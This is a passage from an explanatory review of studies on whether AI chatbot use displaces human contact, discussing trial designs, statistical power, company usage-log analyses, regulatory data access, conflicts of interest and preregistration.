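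People who used the warmer versions felt more understood than those who used the colder ones, by 10.3 points out of 100. They were also sadder when each week's conversations ended (by 6.0 points) and expected to seek more AI companionship in future (by 5.8). These effects were strongest at a moderately warm setting. The warmer versions did not detectably improve social health, a score based on loneliness and social connectedness, which was 0.04 standard deviations (SD) higher than with the colder versions (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10).

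Everyone had a chatbot and the same schedule, so participants had less reason to guess which result the researchers expected, and dropout did not differ between the versions. But comparing the versions cannot detect an effect they all share. If half an hour a week with any chatbot replaced half an hour with friends, the warm and cold groups would both lose that time, and the difference between them would be zero.

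A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. Comparing them with the month-long group could reveal an effect shared by everyone in that group, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies and warned against drawing causal conclusions. They also suggested that heavy use might crowd out healthier activities, since a month of chatting had brought no benefit, though the lack of benefit alone does not show that chatting displaced anything.

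Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned conversation topics. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who debated British policy. This is consistent with the topic of conversation having contributed to the harm in the French trial.

### Two weeks without AI

If chatbots displace human contact gradually, the effect should be easiest to find in people who already use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

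The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD (p = 0.03), and had more frequent in-person interactions, by 0.18 SD (p = 0.02). In daily surveys, it also reported interacting with more people. According to the abstract, time spent socializing rose significantly too. However, the average difference over the two weeks was not significant (p = 0.077), although it grew over that period.

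Two weeks after the break, 442 participants answered another survey, and the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD (p = 0.016). This is hard to explain by AI use alone, because participants were free to use it again. The two-week group reported using it less than the one-day group did, but ChatGPT records from some participants showed no significant difference. People may have kept new habits of turning to friends. They may also have still believed that the break was good for them.

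That belief could also have affected the main results. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may want it to have been worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues had the control group abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem. It also counts in the study's favour that the two-week group did not report significantly better moods or general well-being, since people giving wishful answers probably would have.

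Dropout is a more serious concern. The final survey was completed by 85.9% of the two-week group and 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the bonus for abstaining was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. If the larger bonus retained people who would otherwise have left, they would make up about 12 of every 86 finishers in the two-week group. Dropout alone could explain the whole effect on loneliness only if these people improved by about 0.7 SD more than the other finishers, which is unlikely. But a difference of less than 0.1 SD would be enough to raise the effect's p-value above 0.05.

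The team also departed from its preregistered analysis, which was to compare final scores, adjusted for baseline. The main model instead used all five surveys and adjusted for demographic characteristics. Zhao and colleagues disclosed the changes and reported consistent results without the demographic adjustment. In another check, they used the planned type of model and gave more weight to participants who finished the study but resembled those who dropped out. They describe the estimates as similar in size and direction, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether they were still statistically significant.

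Even if the result is right, it isn't about companionship, because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues argue that AI can displace human contact without anyone confiding in it, because a person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe no longer asks a relative. In 7.7% of the written answers, people in the two-week group mentioned turning to others for help or company they would have sought from AI. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening might gain more from stopping than these participants did, or might only lose a source of comfort. The study also could not include anyone too attached to a chatbot to give it up for $40 a week.

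### How small an effect a trial can detect

Small trials often miss real effects. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, a trial needs a true effect, d, of about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

n per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group. Guingrich and Graziano's trial had 183 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.41 SD or larger. The 155 who finished were enough to detect one of about 0.45 SD or larger.

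Measuring loneliness at baseline reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in final loneliness comes from differences that existed at the start. If baseline and final scores correlate at ρ, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the required n by (1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.8, the 1,570 people become about 565. The table gives the smallest effect that each trial could detect with 80% power. The sample sizes are the numbers of people who finished, except for Li's trial, which uses the number assigned, and the French trial, which uses the number planned.

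| Trial | Comparison | Length | People per group | Detectable effect, no baseline (SD) | With a baseline correlation of 0.8 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 21 days | 78 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Li | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 14 days | 99 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 14 days | 250 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot or short survey | 7 days | 340 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
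| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder chatbot | 4 weeks | 730 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Fréget and colleagues | Personal AI chats or usual habits | 28 days | 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups at each survey without adjusting for the baseline. With 155 people, a 95% confidence interval around a difference of zero would run from about −0.31 to 0.31 SD. Their null result is therefore evidence against large effects, but it is compatible with a harm or benefit three times the size of the effect on loneliness that Zhao's team reported. Kirk and colleagues' null result is much more informative, because their confidence interval makes it unlikely that a warmer chatbot lowers social health by more than 0.02 SD compared with a colder one.

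Significant results can also overstate an effect. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD and found one a third as large. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than the table suggests, but its 95% interval still runs from about −0.19 to −0.01. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, a trial this precise would detect it only about 60% of the time. When the chance of detection is this low, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a smaller effect.

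The French trial has the opposite problem, because with so many participants even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week has a standard deviation of 2.5, an effect of 0.06 SD amounts to one extra dinner alone about every seven weeks.

More participants can't make up for a short trial, and none of these treatments lasted longer than four weeks. Even in that time, people's reactions changed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the novelty faded, and by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting, a sign of attachment, grew over the same month, mostly in the final week. A one-week trial would have measured the larger early gap in engagement but missed most of the increase in sadness.

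Friendships probably take longer than a month to lapse. Zhao and colleagues found that the break reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, as one would expect if displacement builds up over time. But it did not help heavier daily users of AI more than lighter ones. The experiment also did not randomize when people opened their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

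## Company funding, access to usage data and preregistration

Chatbot companies hold much longer records than any four-week trial can produce. Their logs can cover every conversation since a user opened an account, including how long each one lasted. The companies also know when they changed the model, its memory or the rules on what it may discuss. Outside researchers usually have no access to the logs or the dates of these changes.

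In their year-long study of Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed people between September 2024 and September 2025, and again between August 2025 and May 2026. They could not find out whether the company had changed its models, moderation or design in that time, or whether any change had affected their results. If an update had made the chatbots more forgetful, for example, heavy users might have felt worse because a favourite character no longer remembered them. The study would then have linked heavy use to lower well-being even if nobody was seeing less of their friends.

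### OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI staff used the company's own records for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Their software labelled more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name, without anyone reading them. The team compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversations, with the mode's "power users". These were people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

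Power users showed more emotional cues, but most of these came from a small minority. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the labels, while a few triggered them in over half their conversations. A survey of a few hundred people could easily miss this group. The group may still be large, because ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, and one in a thousand would be 400,000 people.

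The logs did not rule out self-selection. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, the voice groups did not clearly show more emotion. The OpenAI team concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

The team also followed power users over three months. For most users, emotional cues stayed steady or became rarer, but they increased in a small group. Some of the decline may come from how people entered the sample, since someone who joins on one of her heaviest days of use will probably be less absorbed later. The team could not tell whether the increases came from ChatGPT or from events in people's lives, and the platform did not collect users' gender.

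OpenAI published the instructions it gave its labelling software, so other researchers can use them on their own data, but they can't repeat the analysis of ChatGPT's logs. Even OpenAI could compare survey answers with conversations for only about 400 people.

### Anthropic's report on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations. The company's software sorted and summarized them using a method meant to keep individual chats private. It classified 131,484 of them, or 2.9%, as "affective", a category that includes coaching, counselling and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

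These figures are shares of conversations, and Anthropic did not analyse individual users. If 100 people have 3,000 conversations in a month, the 2.9% that are affective could come from 87 people who had one each or from three people who had 29 each. Displacement is more plausible in the second case, because those three people would be confiding in Claude almost every day.

Anthropic also found that people's messages became slightly more positive from the start to the end of a conversation. It called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring", but acknowledged that people may start by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral terms. The company had no long-term data and did not examine extreme use, yet it concluded that affective conversations "typically involve seeking advice rather than replacing human connection". But Zhao and colleagues argue that asking an AI for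 advice can itself replace human connection if the person used to ask a friend.

### Data from users and regulators

Researchers can also get chat histories without the company's cooperation by asking users to donate them, as Cheng and colleagues did. They can then survey the donors about their friends and family and match the answers to the chats. But people choose whether to donate, and if those most attached to a companion find their chats too private to share, the study will understate attachment. Donors also can't supply the company's record of what it changed and when.

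Regulators can compel companies to provide information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The makers of Replika and Claude are not on the list. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, explains that such orders let the agency conduct a broad study without pursuing a specific enforcement case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the agency asked how companies make money from user engagement and how they test for negative effects before and after release.

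The resulting report was still forthcoming in late June 2026, according to Miller and Swift's *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told them that lawmakers needed empirical evidence to sort through debates that center on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. The report could reveal what companies have measured, but companies that never asked users about their friends will have no such data to provide. The subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) appear to be a separate matter.

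In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Designation requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can therefore request a chatbot's data under the act only if the chatbot, or a service it belongs to, has been designated. Replika, with about 30 million users worldwide in 2024, would have been too small.

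### Conflicts of interest and evidence of bias

A company that sells chatbots benefits from research that finds them harmless. The trial by Fang and colleagues had eleven authors, four of whom worked for OpenAI. The company helped design and run the trial, and its researchers removed personal details from participants' conversations before MIT received them. The acknowledgments include no funder, no source for the $100 that each participant received for finishing, and no information about whether OpenAI could have stopped publication.

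This is a conflict of interest because some of the people involved had a reason to prefer one result, but it isn't evidence that they distorted anything. Evidence of bias might be an unfavourable outcome that appears in a study's plan but not in the paper, or a tendency for company-backed trials to find less harm than similar independent ones. There are too few comparable trials to check for such a tendency.

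The published results don't seem slanted to protect the company's product. The team reported worse outcomes among heavier users, and Bloomberg covered the trial under a headline linking ChatGPT to loneliness. The researchers acknowledged that the trial had no group without a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues, who did not work for a chatbot company, made the same choice, so it need not have been a way to avoid bad news. Selective publication is harder to rule out, because outsiders would not hear of the studies a company shelved.

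Academics have incentives too, since a finding of harm can bring press coverage, citations and grants. Ophir and colleagues point out that the media spread the trial's conclusions about harm before peer review, and they compare the concern about chatbots to earlier fears about screen time. But they are themselves hopeful about chatbots, which they argue could relieve overburdened mental health services. University researchers have overstated results in both directions. Zhang and colleagues overstated the evidence for displacement in their abstract, and De Freitas and colleagues overstated the evidence for lasting relief in their working paper.

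### What preregistration can prevent

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect or see the data. Readers can then tell whether a result was predicted or noticed afterwards. This matters because researchers who run many tests will often find something by chance. If a chatbot has no effect and they run k independent tests at the usual 5% level, then

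chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

With five tests, the chance is 23%. A researcher who reports only the significant one can make it look like a discovery.

Preregistration doesn't prevent false positives if the plan allows many tests. Fang and colleagues preregistered two questions, each with four outcomes. The first compared two voice conditions with text, and the second compared two kinds of assigned topic with open-ended conversation, which makes 16 tests in all. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. The real figure is probably lower because the outcomes are related, but the risk still makes it less surprising that the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the conditions. Neither question was about the amount of time people spent with ChatGPT, which produced the best-known finding.

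Among the other main studies, the French trial by Fréget and colleagues had an analysis plan, and Zhao and colleagues preregistered their deactivation experiment but departed from the plan. Folk and Dunn's analyses were exploratory. OpenAI's platform analysis is best treated as exploratory too, because the preregistered questions concerned only the accompanying trial. Exploratory findings can be correct, but they need to be tested on new data.

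Preregistration also can't fix a weak comparison or a poor measure. A preregistered trial comparing Replika with Wordle would still miss displacement through lost time, and respondents to a preregistered loneliness scale could still count their chatbot as company. Preregistering a study doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the results, either. AsPredicted, the registry that Fang's team used, lets authors keep a plan private indefinitely, so an unpublished study may have no public record.

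### Longer studies and what they cost

Ophir and colleagues recommend assigning the amount of chatbot use. Researchers could do this by randomly giving participants limits of 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day. Some people would ignore their limit, so the researchers would have to compare the groups as assigned. Sorting people by how long they actually chatted would reintroduce self-selection.

In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), Cathy Fang, the trial's lead author, suggests adding a group without AI and recruiting people who already have severe loneliness or depression. These people may have the most to gain or lose, so it is ethically difficult to assign them an hour a day with a chatbot that might isolate them further. Companies could run such experiments on their own users far more cheaply, but the OpenAI researchers believe users should know about and agree to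 any experiment on their emotional well-being.

Zhang and colleagues call for three or more surveys, repeated prompts during daily life, or continuous logs of chatbot use. With three surveys, researchers could check whether heavy use at the first is followed by less human contact at the second, and then by lower well-being at the third. With logs and daily surveys combined, they could see the order of events within a week, such as whether Marta, the companion user from the earlier example, chats for longer on evenings when a friend has cancelled or starts cancelling on friends after long evenings of chatting.

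Product changes can serve as natural experiments, because users don't choose when they happen. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Researchers could measure how much time 17-year-old users spent with friends before and after the change, and compare them with 18-year-olds, who kept their access. A larger increase among the 17-year-olds would suggest that the chatbot had displaced human contact. But researchers would need measurements from before the change, and some teenagers probably switched to another chatbot or lied about their age. Zhang and colleagues were collecting data at the time, but only from adults.

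Researchers could find more such opportunities if companies announced their changes. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*. They call for public change logs and, for each version, a system card documenting the model's testing and limits. They also propose repeated audits of the same product.

Long studies need many recruits because people drop out. Without a baseline measurement, a two-group trial needs about 3,140 finishers to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. If only 37.1% stayed for a year, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would have to recruit nearly 8,500 people, or about 3,000 if they could adjust for a baseline that correlated at 0.8 with the final score. At $100 per finisher, the larger trial would cost $314,000 in payments alone. Strict rules add to the losses, as when Fang's team excluded people who missed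 three daily tasks in a row, sent too few messages or returned surveys late.

Researchers may also want to improve their questions partway through a study. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to choose one main reason for using Character.AI, but found that many had several. In the second survey, they had people rate each reason separately. The new question was better, but the answers were no longer directly comparable with those from the first survey.

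A company may well replace its model before a two-year study ends. Researchers can avoid this by running their own chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did. But people paid to talk to a research chatbot may never become as attached to it as they would to a companion they had chosen.
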